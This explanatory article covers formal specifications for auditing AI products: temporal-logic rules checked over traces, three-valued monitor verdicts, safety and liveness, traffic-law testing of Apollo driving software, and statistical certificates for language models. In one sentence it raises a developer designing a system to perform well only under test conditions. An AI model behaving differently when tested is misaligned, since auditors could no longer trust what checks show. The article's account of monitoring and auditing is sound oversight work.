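# Formal specifications in AI auditing: testing before release, auditing logs and monitoring systems in use

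## What a formal specification is and how an audit uses it

A formal specification is a rule written in a language with exact grammar and meaning, so that a program can check a record of what a system did and decide whether the system followed the rule. Engineers have long used such rules to check hardware, software and business processes. More recently, researchers have applied them to products built around large language models, the systems behind chatbots and "agents", which act over many steps by calling outside tools such as a booking system or a file store. In this setting, an audit compares a product's behaviour with stated rules. If a rule is formal, two auditors who run it over the same labelled record get the same answer.

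Auditors can't take that agreement for granted. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American criminal courts used to estimate whether a defendant would offend again. The news organisation ProPublica compared false positive rates and reported a bias against Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same reoffending rate in each group. Both sides used the same underlying data but disagreed about which fairness rule the tool should meet.

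The need is greatest for firms that build a product on someone else's model, because they answer for what the product does and often know little about how it works. The usual cautionary example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt bought two full-price flights, relying on the airline's chatbot, which said customers could claim the cheaper bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying. The airline's policy in fact ruled out claims after travel. The tribunal rejected the argument that Air Canada was not liable for the chatbot's information, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay $812.02.

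### When the check happens, and what the checker can see

Air Canada had three chances to catch the error. It could have tested the chatbot before release, reviewed stored conversations (an offline audit), or run a program that checked each reply as the chatbot produced it (runtime monitoring).

At each of these moments the checker can usually see the system's inputs and outputs but not its code, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its internal states. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) defines such a black-box system mathematically. At step *t* the model *M* receives an input *i*<sub>t</sub> and returns an output *o*<sub>t</sub> that depends on all the inputs and outputs so far, and the checker learns nothing about *M* beyond those pairs. An input may be empty, so the definition also covers a model that keeps writing sentence after sentence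 from a single prompt.

Before release, the product's developer does the testing, sometimes with help from a hired third party. Even if the product is a black box, the tester can choose the inputs, repeat and reword them, and simulate ten thousand customers overnight. But simulated customers may not behave like real ones. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that after launch, data shifts, users change their habits in response to the product, and people find uses that nobody planned for. A developer can also design a product to perform well only under test conditions, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

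An offline audit examines existing records. The deployer, the firm that offers the product to customers, holds the logs. Its compliance staff may read them, as may an outside auditor or a regulator with the power to request them. The auditor sees the black box only through this fixed record, so they cannot try new inputs or recover events that the logging software failed to store. However, the logs record real customers' use of the product, and the check does not delay that use.

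The deployer does almost all runtime monitoring, because the monitor (the program that reads the record step by step and reports the rule's current status) has to run where the system's traffic passes. It observes the black box as a stream and can see only the steps up to the present. The monitor also shares time and memory with the product, so it has to use little of either. If it can block or change an action before the action takes effect, this is called runtime enforcement.

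Regulators mostly work from documents and logs, while independent researchers and ordinary users can only probe the released product from outside, so who may see what is itself disputed. The rule being checked, however, can stay the same at each stage. Alamdari and colleagues note that an auditor can use any monitor to check logs by feeding it the stored record one step at a time and collecting its answers. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, similarly sorts checks on agents into those before, during and after execution. "Before" here means before an agent carries out a plan, which may be long after the product's release.

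### Traces, propositions and labels

A monitor reads a trace, which is the sequence of a system's inputs, outputs and actions. The system might be an agent that runs the order desk of a small shop.

| Step | What happens | Propositions true at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer orders a kettle | ordered |
| 2 | The agent asks for card details | none |
| 3 | The payment service returns an approval | paid |
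| 4 | The agent calls the warehouse tool to send the kettle | ship |

The right-hand column holds propositions, basic statements that are true or false at one step. The logic then uses only that column, not the middle one.

The labelling function turns the middle column into the right-hand one. Formally, it takes the trace so far and returns the set of propositions that hold at the latest step. A few lines of code are enough for steps 3 and 4, because a payment approval and a call to the warehouse tool (a "tool call", with its arguments and its result) arrive as structured data. Free text is harder to label because a chat log has no field that records, for example, whether an agent greeted a customer warmly. Alamdari and colleagues therefore let almost anything serve as a labelling function: a hand-written rule, a trained classifier, a unit test, a person, or another language model that answers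 a narrow question about the latest step.

In the Air Canada case, the hard part of the check would have been labelling the chatbot's reply. The rule needed to catch it is simple: never offer a bereavement refund after travel. The reply did not use those words. It invited customers who had "already travelled" to send in a form within 90 days, and a labeller would have had to recognise that sentence as the forbidden offer. The logical part of the check would then have been trivial, but it could not have made up for a missed label. Labelling errors can also make the verdict wrong in the kettle example. If the labeller misses the approval at step 3, a proper shipment looks like a violation, and if it records an approval that never came, a real violation goes undetected.

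A formal specification lets an audit separate judgements about language from tracking the sequence and timing of events. Checking whether an agent shipped any order before its payment cleared, somewhere in four hundred steps, involves both tasks. It is easier to check whether a payment approval arrived at one particular step. Alamdari and colleagues build their TRAC algorithms on this division, using language models to label single steps and a formal monitor to track sequence and timing across them.

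### Rules about order and time

Auditors of agents most often write specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), which dates from a 1977 paper by the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. LTL combines the ordinary connectives "not", "and", "or" and "implies" with four operators for describing later steps.

| Written | Read | True at a step when |
|---|---|---|
| `X a` | next a | a is true at the following step |
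| `F a` | eventually a | a is true now or at some later step |
| `G a` | always a | a is true now and at every later step |
| `a U b` | a until b | b is true now or at some later step, and a is true at every step before that one |

The logic needs only X and U, because the other operators can be defined from them. "Eventually a" is the same as "true until a", and "always a" is the same as "not eventually not a". Operators can be nested, so `G F a` means that a keeps recurring forever. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first step. The standard definition assumes that traces never end, which causes most of the problems discussed later.

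Alamdari and colleagues give several business rules of the sort that a firm might want to check. One is that the agent must not ship a product until after payment is confirmed. The obvious translation is

`(not ship) U paid`

and it is slightly wrong, twice. The operator U has a promise built into it: b must come true at some point. A customer who fills a basket and wanders off never pays, so under this formula the shop has broken its rule although it shipped nothing. The repair is to allow for the case where no shipment ever happens, `((not ship) U paid) or G(not ship)`, a pattern common enough to have its own name, "weak until". The other slip concerns timing. U puts no condition on a at the step where b comes true, so an agent that ships in the same step as the payment clears is in the right under the formula, and arguably in the wrong under the English, which has "until after". Whether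 that matters depends on how finely the log divides time. A lawyer would never ask. A program has to have an answer.

Another of their rules is that the agent must not process a transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation:

`G((process and over_10000) implies authorised)`

The formula means that at every step, if the agent processes a transaction over $10,000, then "authorised" is true. Suppose a manager approves such a transaction at step 4 and the agent executes it at step 9. If the labelling function marks "authorised" as true only at step 4, the formula fails at step 9 and the monitor reports a violation that never took place. The proposition has to mean "a human has approved this transaction by now", which is why the labelling function gets the whole history and not just the latest message.

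Their rule for a customer-service agent is to greet the customer warmly and give an identification number before any further conversation. This becomes two "until" formulas, `(not further_talk) U greeted` and `(not further_talk) U id_given`, because the greeting and the number may come at different steps. The formulas are easy to write and specify exactly when the greeting must come. Almost all the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a warm greeting, which the formulas don't define.

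An LTL formula is also evaluated on one trace at a time, so LTL can't be used for the COMPAS question, where both sides compared rates across thousands of people. For such cases, the framework in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* lets a check return a number, such as how often an event occurs, instead of a verdict.

### Why there are three verdicts

An LTL formula is either true or false of an infinite trace, but an auditor only has a finite one, such as a day's log or the steps a monitor has processed so far. The audit therefore needs a way to report on a rule whose truth may depend on later steps.

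*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) defines three verdicts for a finite trace, based on every way the trace could continue. The verdict is *satisfied* if the rule holds under every continuation, *violated* if it fails under every continuation, and *undecided* if it holds under some and fails under others. Most later work adopts this approach.

When the shipping rule is checked against the kettle order, the verdict is "undecided" after steps 1 and 2, because the agent might still ship too early. At step 3 the payment clears, and the verdict becomes "satisfied" because nothing after that can break the rule for this order. If the agent had called the warehouse at step 2, the verdict would have been "violated" from then on, even if the payment had cleared later.

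A monitor needs the third verdict because, with only two, it must report an undecided case as either satisfied or violated. Bauer and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program must not start a thread (a parallel strand of execution) before it has finished initialising, which has the same form as the shipping rule. A monitor that treats "undecided" as satisfied reports success while the program can still break the rule, and one that treats it as violated raises an alarm every time a program starts. The difference between "this cannot now go wrong" and "this has not gone wrong yet" is central to an audit report.

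A monitor can compute these verdicts without enumerating possible futures. Bauer and colleagues translate the rule into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace one step at a time, and translate the rule's negation into another. They mark the states from which some acceptable future still exists and run both machines side by side. If the rule's machine can no longer be in a marked state, the verdict is violated. If the negation's machine can no longer be in one, the verdict is satisfied. Until then, it is undecided. The combined monitor gives a definite verdict as soon as the trace justifies one. For the thread rule, it has three states. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the rule, but for a well-known collection of specification patterns from real projects, almost all the monitors had a size below 100, counting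 states and transitions together.

### Safety, liveness and the invoice that is never late

For some rules, an audit can never reach one of the definite verdicts, however long the log is. Whether a rule has this problem depends mostly on an old distinction.

A safety property is a rule whose every violation shows after finitely many steps. For example, if an agent breaks the rule "never ship before payment", it does so at a particular step, and the log up to that step proves the violation. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, and no finite trace can violate it, because the required event could still happen after the trace ends. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, by Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, also distinguishes the two by whether a finite trace can expose a violation.

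Many rules combine safety and liveness. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, give a new proof of a classic theorem that every property of endless traces is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. The first, faulty version of the shipping rule, `(not ship) U paid`, combines "never ship before payment", which is safety, with "payment eventually comes", which is liveness. A shop that only wants to prevent shipping before payment needs only the safety half. While an order for an abandoned basket stays open, both versions are undecided, since the agent might still ship it unpaid. If nobody ever pays and nothing ever ships, the safety half is satisfied but the full formula is violated.

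Now take a rule for an accounts agent: every invoice is eventually paid. Alamdari and colleagues use it as their example of a requirement in which the gap between two events may be a day or several months. In LTL it reads

`G(invoice implies F paid)`

No finite log, however long, can show whether the agent kept or broke the rule. Even if an invoice has been unpaid for nine years, the agent might pay it tomorrow, because the formula sets no limit on how long "eventually" may take. Even if the agent has paid every invoice so far, another may arrive tomorrow and never be paid. Since every finite log has a continuation that satisfies the rule and one that violates it, the verdict is always undecided. Amjad and colleagues make this argument for the general form, in which every request must eventually receive an acknowledgement, and conclude that no runtime monitor will ever be useful for it.

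This is harder to check than an ordinary liveness property such as `F paid`, which an auditor can confirm by finding one payment in the log. With "always" wrapped around "eventually", the auditor can neither confirm nor refute the property from the log.

The remedy is a deadline. Require payment within 30 days and the rule becomes

`G(invoice implies F≤30 paid)`

where `F≤30` means "now or within the next 30 steps", with one step per day. The new operator adds no power to the logic. It abbreviates a chain of thirty nested nexts: paid today, or else tomorrow, or else the day after that, and so on. But it changes what a log can show. Suppose a log ends on day 90. Invoice A arrived on day 5 and the agent paid it on day 20, which is in order. Invoice B arrived on day 40, and by the close of day 70 the agent had not paid it. At that step the verdict turns to violated and stays there, even if the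 money goes out on day 71. Invoice C arrived on day 75 and is still open. It cannot count against the agent before day 105.

*Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) described this shift in general terms. A requirement that a response come "eventually" is a classic liveness property, while a requirement that it come within a fixed time behaves in many ways like a safety property. Whoever wrote the rule probably had a time limit in mind all along. According to *From Liveness to Promptness*, designers who write "eventually" tend to mean "within some bound", without having settled what the bound is. An accounts department that has never stated a limit in days still has one in practice, and writing the specification forces someone to state it.

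Even with the deadline, the invoice rule can never reach *satisfied* on a log that is still growing, since a future invoice may always go unpaid. The auditor can report at most that no violation has occurred so far. If one proposition covers all invoices and another covers all payments, a single payment to anyone counts as paying every outstanding invoice, so the auditor needs a separate pair of propositions for each invoice. The trace also needs a clock, because if its steps are tool calls and not days, thirty steps may pass in a minute. Bauer and colleagues extend their method to a timed version of the logic for this purpose, though the monitors are harder to build. A missed deadline produces no event of its own, so a monitor that runs only when the agent acts will not detect the lapse while the agent is idle.

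Another option is to treat the trace as finished. A plan that an agent has written down but not yet carried out is a complete, finite list of actions, and a customer-service conversation that both parties have left is more or less complete too. Dantas and colleagues define safety for agents' plans in a finite-trace version of LTL, in which "eventually" means "before the end" and every rule comes out true or false. An invoice still unpaid at the last step is then a breach. This works for a closed conversation but badly for a running accounts department, where an invoice that came in ten minutes before the log was cut would count against the agent. Amjad and colleagues argue that a monitor should keep to infinite traces for this reason, since the system carries on after the observation stops. An auditor who takes over a log has to find out whether the system had finished or only the recording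 had stopped, because the same rule and the same log can give different verdicts in the two cases.

### Checking traces is not proving

Everything so far concerns a system's observed behavior. A more ambitious branch of formal methods tries to show that a system cannot break a rule at all. In model checking, a program explores every execution that a precise description of the system allows. In theorem proving, people or programs prove from such a description that the rule holds, and software checks each logical step. Amjad and colleagues used theorem proving for their own theorems about monitoring, in the proof assistant Isabelle.

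Bauer and colleagues distinguish model checking from runtime monitoring. Model checking requires a description of the system before it runs, and the number of states to explore often becomes unmanageable. A monitor only checks whether a single trace is among those the rule permits, which is a much smaller problem, and it can do this even when the system is a black box. As with ordinary testing, a million clean conversations are evidence that the next one will be clean, but they don't prove it.

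Most auditors of AI products can't choose between proof and monitoring, because they don't have the model's weights, let alone a tractable description of what the weights do. The question remains whether someone who has the weights, such as the model's developer, could prove once that the system always follows the shipping rule, so that nobody would need to monitor it for violations.

Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the task as showing that an output property holds for every input in some region, whereas a test covers a single input. The most common property is that an image classifier keeps its answer when every pixel may shift by a small amount. For networks built from the standard ReLU unit, which passes positive numbers through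 and turns negative ones into zero, the problem is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Verification can also run out of memory. The weights of one layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take up about four gigabytes, and the verifier needs more memory for its own calculations.

The field's annual competition gives a fair idea of how large a network current verification tools can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers benchmarks whose largest network is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, and the team that proposed them had cut down the layers to make them manageable. The one benchmark that classifies sentences uses a network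 with about 4,000 parameters, while large language models have many billions. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem. They also warn that a counterexample very close to a property's boundary may be valid or not depending on the numerical details of how a computer runs the network, so even a finished proof may not describe the deployed system exactly.

Checking a chatbot's response to every message a customer might send is harder than checking the effect of small shifts in pixels. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read, there are roughly 10<sup>47</sup> different messages of just ten tokens. A verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst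 case, have to try them all. Agarwal and colleagues instead replace the model, a transformer with a single layer, with a simpler machine that a program can analyse.

Larger computers and better algorithms may well extend these limits, but a proof about the model's weights would still not establish that the agent follows a rule such as "Do not ship until payment is confirmed", which concerns a warehouse and a bank. Whether the agent obeys depends on the model, the instructions the shop gave it, the software that passes along its tool calls, and whether the payment service returned "approved" or timed out and left the agent to guess. The instructions, the software and the payment service can all change without anyone retraining the model. The trace records what all these parts did together, to the extent that it was logged.

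## Testing driving software against traffic law

A driving simulator largely removes the problem of incomplete logs. It computes the position and speed of every car and pedestrian and the colour of every light, so a tester can record all of them. The tester doesn't have to invent the rules either, because every country has a traffic code. Before 2022, tools for testing driving software tended to check only whether the car reached its destination without hitting anything, so software that ran every red light on an empty road would have passed.

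In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) wrote Chinese traffic regulations as formulas, and their program searched a simulator for scenes in which Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, would break them. They treated Apollo as a black box. They gave it the true positions of surrounding objects, as Baidu recommended, because its perception software was unfinished. The results therefore concern Apollo's decisions, not its ability to recognise a pedestrian.

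### A score instead of a verdict

LawBreaker's rule language builds on signal temporal logic (STL). Propositions in linear temporal logic are only true or false, but STL formulas can compare measured quantities with thresholds, so a speed limit can be written as `G(speed < 60)`. STL also puts time limits on the operators, like the 30-day limit on invoices.

STL can give each trace a number, the robustness score, which measures how far the trace is from breaking the rule. A positive score means that the car obeyed, and a negative one means that it didn't. The program builds the score up from the parts of the formula:

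| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| `speed < 60`, at one step | 60 minus the speed |
| `not a` | the score of a with its sign reversed |
| `a and b` | the lower of the two scores |
| `a or b` | the higher of the two scores |
| `G a` | the lowest score of a at any step |
| `F a` | the highest score of a at any step |

Suppose the limit is 60 km/h and the log contains speeds of 52, 58 and 63 km/h. The margins are 8, 2 and -3, and the score for "always" is the lowest margin, -3. The car broke the rule by 3 km/h at its worst moment, and driving below the limit later cannot raise the score.

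The score is most useful when the car has broken no law. A drive at 52, 55 and 57 scores 3, and a drive at 52, 58 and 59 scores 1. Both are legal, so a pass-or-fail verdict would not distinguish them. A tester looking for violations should start from the second drive, which came closer to the limit, and change the scene a little.

The score covers only the recorded steps, so it misses a burst of speed between two of them. Partly for this reason, Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues (2026) object to sampling at regular intervals in *MakSafe*. Their small prototype instead forecasts from one decision to the next. In their example, a car nearing a fork can safely take the left lane, but in the right lane it would come within two seconds of hitting a slower vehicle.

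### From a legal article to a failing scene

Article 38 of the Chinese regulations covers traffic lights. When the light is yellow, vehicles that have crossed the stop line may continue. Sun and colleagues turned this into two formulas, given here in simplified form:

`G((yellow and at_line) implies F≤2 (speed > 0.5))`

`G((yellow and just_before_line) implies F≤3 (speed < 0.5))`

A car that has reached the line must be moving within two time steps, and a car just short of it must have almost stopped within three. Sun and colleagues chose these numbers, which are not in the article, and users can change them.

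LawBreaker's formulas describe the road from the driver's point of view, with signals such as "the traffic light ahead" or "a pedestrian with priority ahead", so the same formula works at any junction. An earlier rule language required testers to name each light and vehicle on a particular map and rewrite the rule for each new scene.

The program then lists the different ways to break each rule. For example, a car that must drive slowly in fog or snow breaks the rule if at any point it drives too fast in fog or too fast in snow. The program looks for each violation separately because they may reveal different faults. It listed 82 ways to break the testable rules.

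For each target, LawBreaker scores the violation and not the rule, which reverses the sign. In the speeding example it would score `F(speed > 60)`, get 3, and count any result of zero or more as a success. Pushing this score up is the same as pushing the rule's own score down. (A car doing exactly 60 would count as speeding.)

The search is a genetic algorithm. It starts with 20 random scenes, runs Apollo in each, and scores the recorded trace against every target it has not yet hit. For each target it keeps the scene that came closest. It then combines and alters those scenes to produce the next 20, changing the weather, the time of day, or the positions and speeds of other road users. After 20 such rounds it has run 420 tests. The program keeps vehicles on the road but may put obstacles anywhere. Sun and colleagues give the example of "a meteorite on the crosswalk".

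### What Apollo broke

Sun and colleagues counted 60 rules that constrain a vehicle's behaviour. They could write formulas for 57 of them but could test only 24, so in this case the simulator was a much bigger obstacle than the wording of the law. The simulator had no railway crossings or arrow lights, and Apollo had no sensor for an open door. They could not test any of the 12 motorway rules.

Counting sub-rules, Apollo broke 14 of the 24 traffic rules. Those 14 belong to eight articles. Version 5.0 broke 12 and version 6.0 broke all 14. In one test, Apollo reached the stop line as the light turned yellow, hesitated, and then crossed on red. In others, it drove fast through heavy rain or fog, or misjudged the distance to a turning bus and hit it.

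Apollo had accidents in 173 of the tests in which it broke a traffic law, 77 with version 5.0 and 96 with version 6.0. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the deep learning model in version 6.0, which drove more aggressively than the hand-written program in 5.0. They say the violations caused the accidents, but their stated criterion requires only that both happened in the same test. The total also doesn't show how often Apollo would crash on a real road, because the testing program searched for scenes in which it would drive badly.

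The search itself hit only a few more targets than random testing did. Depending on the scene and the version, it hit an average of 16 to 25 of the 82 targets per run, compared with 15 to 24 for purely random scenes, and the largest gap was under five. Most of the benefit seems to have come from having the formulas, since random testing that checked only for collisions would have missed every violation that ended without a crash.

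At least one of the 14 violations is doubtful. Article 58 requires fog lights and hazard lights in fog, but LawBreaker's list of signals marks both as unavailable in Apollo, so Apollo could hardly have complied.

The green-light rule has a more serious problem. Under Article 38, vehicles facing a green light "are allowed to pass", but turning vehicles must not hinder pedestrians or traffic going straight on. The formula, again simplified, is

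`G((green and near_junction and not priority_vehicle and not priority_pedestrian) implies F≤2 (speed > 0.5))`

The article permits a car to go, but the formula requires it to and omits the actual prohibition. If a pedestrian with priority is crossing, the part before "implies" is false, so the formula requires nothing of the car at that step. A car could therefore turn through a crowded crossing on green without violating the formula, but would violate it by waiting a few seconds too long at an empty one. Sun and colleagues classify standing still at a green light as "inefficiency" rather than dangerous behaviour, but they still count it as a violation of Article 38.

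Auditors who ran this formula would agree with each other but be wrong about the law. Someone therefore has to compare the formula with the text of the law, clause by clause. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat that comparison as a research problem of its own in *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*.

### Later searches

The 2022 results concern old versions of Apollo, and newer testing programs find more violations. *Testing Automated Driving Systems by Breaking Many Laws Efficiently* (2023) introduced ABLE, which learns to generate varied scenes instead of breeding them, and added 16 testable articles of Singapore's traffic law. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ROMAN*, trained a neural network on 12,800 scenes from LawBreaker and tested Apollo 8.0 in a different simulator, CARLA. They also had a language model rate how severe and common each violation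 is, so that the search would favour the dangerous ones.

ROMAN produced a violation of each of its 81 formulas. On the four road layouts in the comparison, LawBreaker missed four to nine formulas and ABLE missed up to three. At a junction of two-way roads, ROMAN's scenes averaged 6.4 violations, compared with 5.9 for ABLE and 4.1 for LawBreaker. But Chi and colleagues had picked rules that translate directly into STL, so the 81 formulas don't cover all of Chinese traffic law. The team also reused some of LawBreaker's formulas, including one for right turns on red that again requires a car to move when the law only permits it to.

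Some groups have moved away from temporal formulas. *VioHawk* (2024) marks areas of the map as hazardous at each moment, such as a junction while the light is red, and tries to make the car drive into them. In *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (2026), VioHawk triggered nine of ten types of violation in Apollo, and a newer tool, SLaFE, triggered all ten.

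Language models now do some of the translation too. In *Facilitating Logical Flaw Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems Through LLM-Empowered Oracle Generation*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) used them to produce 55 checks from the laws of four countries and regions. The checks detected violations with 95.5% accuracy. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) got 15 of 20 German rules right.

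### Correcting the route before the car drives it

Formulas used to find faults before release can also prevent them on the road. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) builds a runtime enforcement program around the LawBreaker formulas. The program sits between the part of Apollo that plans the route and the part that steers and brakes. The plan gives the car's positions over the next few seconds, and Apollo also predicts what other road users will do. Together these form a trace of the near future, which REDriver can score against the formulas before any of it happens.

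In one example, the stop line is 44 metres away and the light will soon turn red. REDriver scores longer and longer stretches of the plan, and the scores fall as the car nears the line, from 42 to 28.66, 17.17 and 6.15. The fourth point, six seconds ahead, is the first to take the score below the safety threshold of 10. REDriver then calculates which signal would raise the score fastest if it changed slightly (the gradient), which in this case is the distance to the line. It moves the fourth point back by 7.7 metres, which raises the score to 13.85, and passes on the corrected plan.

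The score works well for distances and speeds but makes less sense for colours, which REDriver has to code as numbers. Yellow is 0, green is 1 and red is 2, so green scores as closer to red than yellow does.

Sun and colleagues tested REDriver by replaying scenes in which Apollo was known to break the law. They counted a rule as enforced if the car obeyed it in more than half of the repetitions, and REDriver enforced seven of the 14 broken rules. They attribute the seven failures to missing simulator support. For instance, the simulated car did not respond when REDriver sent the command to switch on the fog lights.

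They also ran three junction scenes 100 times each against the whole of Article 38, with Apollo 7.0:

| Scene | Apollo alone | REDriver, threshold 0.7 | REDriver, threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined junction | 40 | 99 | 80 |
| Single-direction junction | 18 | 95 | 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 50 | 43 |

The numbers count the runs in which the car obeyed traffic law. A threshold that is too high makes REDriver correct plans that were fine, and at the single-direction junction it then changed over 40% of them. Traffic at the T-junction was heavy, and Apollo sometimes issued a stop command, which overrides any plan. The checks took under 2.5 milliseconds on average, so speed was not a problem.

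The two large gains are less impressive than they look. Sun and colleagues explain that Apollo had failed there because it was too cautious at green lights, and REDriver got it to drive on. Much of the improvement, then, is obedience to a duty that the formula added to the law. Reusing a specification saves work, but a mistake that merely produced a false alarm in testing can push a moving car into a junction once the same formula controls it. (An overlapping group later built AgentSpec, which applies runtime rules to language-model agents.)

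### Rules that resist a formula

Only three of the 60 Chinese rules were too vague for LawBreaker. One of them governs priority on mountain roads, and another requires drivers to obey the instructions of ferry staff. But this count depends on how willing one is to replace vague wording with a number. Sun and colleagues wrote a formula for Article 42, which allows drivers to pass a flashing yellow light "after confirming safety", and let users add their own conditions.

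Other legal systems rely more on such phrases. Drivers in Britain, for example, must drive with due care and attention. According to *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021), rules for drivers are typically vaguer than the technical standards for manufacturers, which lets them cover situations that nobody foresaw and balance competing values. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) similarly argues that undefined terms in German law keep the law flexible but create legal uncertainty. Replacing such a term with a formula that has a fixed threshold removes that flexibility.

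One way to find a threshold is to look at past court rulings. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a team that worked with legal experts on the German duty to keep a "sufficient distance". The team drew on court rulings and on the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h, so 50 metres at 100 km/h. The German code also requires drivers to be able to stop even if the car in front brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025) expresses this requirement as a formula based on the speeds and braking limits of the two cars, and uses it to check driving decisions made by a language model.

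In *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used drone-style recordings of Chinese roads to decide what phrases such as "not impede" mean in practice. They count a manoeuvre as acceptable if it risks no crash and doesn't make another driver brake or swerve noticeably. In 99% of lane changes the car spent no more than six seconds on the line, so they set the limit at six seconds. Good and bad lane changes were harder to separate by the gap to the car behind. The chosen threshold missed 8 bad lane changes and wrongly flagged 160 good ones, a false-positive rate of 24%, which is high for a monitor they intend for law enforcement.

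The study's most awkward finding concerns rules with exact numbers. When these rules were read literally, 95% of the monitored vehicles broke the motorway speed rules and 84% broke the rule on following distance. The roads were congested, and one of the rules sets a minimum of 100 km/h in the left lane. A police officer would not fine every driver in a traffic jam, but a monitor with no exception for congestion would report nearly all of them.

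The logic needs some structure to handle exceptions. A paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) puts Queensland's overtaking rules into defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logic distinguishes what a driver must do from what a driver may do, a distinction that the green-light formula lost. In defeasible logic, a more specific rule can override a general one. Manas and colleagues also describe "rulebooks", which rank rules by importance. Under a rulebook, a car may cross a solid line to avoid hitting someone, and the log can record which higher rule justified it.

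Manas and colleagues report that most projects still cover only part of a traffic code, such as motorway driving or basic junctions, and that keeping a full code up to date would be daunting. Public authorities could take on some of this work. In 2021 the US Federal Highway Administration began developing a prototype database of traffic regulations for automated vehicles. With a shared database, developers would not each have to choose their own thresholds, and outside auditors would have a common version of the rules to test against.

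## Statistical certificates for language models before release

A developer deciding whether to release a chatbot needs to know how often it will break a rule, because over millions of messages a language model will probably break any useful rule. Isha Chaudhary, Gagandeep Singh and their colleagues, most of them at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, estimate this rate by drawing prompts at random and checking the model's answers. They call the result a certificate. A targeted search for failures, such as LawBreaker's, can't provide this estimate. The method treats the model as a black box, so a firm can use it on a model it rents from someone else.

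### The form of the specification

The specification consists of a probability distribution over prompts and a yes-or-no property of the answer. The certificate gives lower and upper bounds, usually with 95% confidence, on the probability that the model's answer to a prompt drawn from that distribution has the property.

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, applied this to social bias with a tool called LLMCert-B. Their specification is

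`C(Δ, D, L) = Pr[D(L(P1), ..., L(Ps)) = 0], with P drawn from Δ`

Here P is a set of prompts that are identical except for the demographic group they mention, such as requests about a male engineer and a female engineer. L is the model, and D is a bias detector that evaluates the answers together and returns 0 if it finds no bias. The definition excludes prompts where the group matters to the answer, such as a request for advice on becoming a parent.

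Only the distribution has an exact definition here. "Unbiased" means whatever the detector accepts, so the detector plays the part of a labelling function.

### Writing the distribution as a program

A distribution over prompts is usually too large to list, so the group writes a short program that produces one random prompt each time it runs. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, designed a programming language for this purpose. One of their programs tests whether a model that reads images knows when a car should brake in the rain. In simplified form:

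```
estimateProb 0.05 200 "Clopper-Pearson":
    obstacle := sample({barrier, nothing})
    scene    := car + obstacle ahead + heavy rain
    image    := Scenic(scene)
    answer   := model(image, "Is it necessary to stop?")
    correct  := "yes" if obstacle = barrier, else "no"
    toEstimate(answer = correct)
```

The first line sets the number of samples to 200 and allows a 5% chance of error. The second line picks the obstacle at random, and the developer can add weights so that, say, one scene in ten has a barrier. Scenic is a separate program that builds the scene in a driving simulator and returns a picture. Since the second line sets the obstacle, the right answer is already known and nobody needs to label the image.

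Most Lumos programs draw their prompts from a graph. For a medical test, the graph links drugs to the diseases they treat and the diseases that rule them out. The program turns a random part of the graph into a question, such as which drug treats hypertension but is unsuitable for people with asthma. For a test of long conversations, each node is a harmful question, and edges join questions with similar meanings. The program walks from node to node, asks the model three questions in a row, and counts the conversation as safe only if all three answers are safe.

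The statistics require samples that are independent and come from the same distribution. Each conversation counts as one sample, so its three answers may depend on each other, but nothing may carry over from one conversation to the next. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore require every outside tool, including any language model that judges the answers, to start fresh on each run and stay unchanged throughout the test.

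They also want policy staff to be able to read the specifications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote correct Lumos programs for all six of their test cases after they reworded the descriptions up to three times. The programs were about half as long as equivalent Python.

### Deriving the bound

Suppose that the model fails on an unknown share p of the distribution. A tester draws n prompts independently and counts k failures. The chance of seeing k failures or fewer is

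`Σ (j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)`

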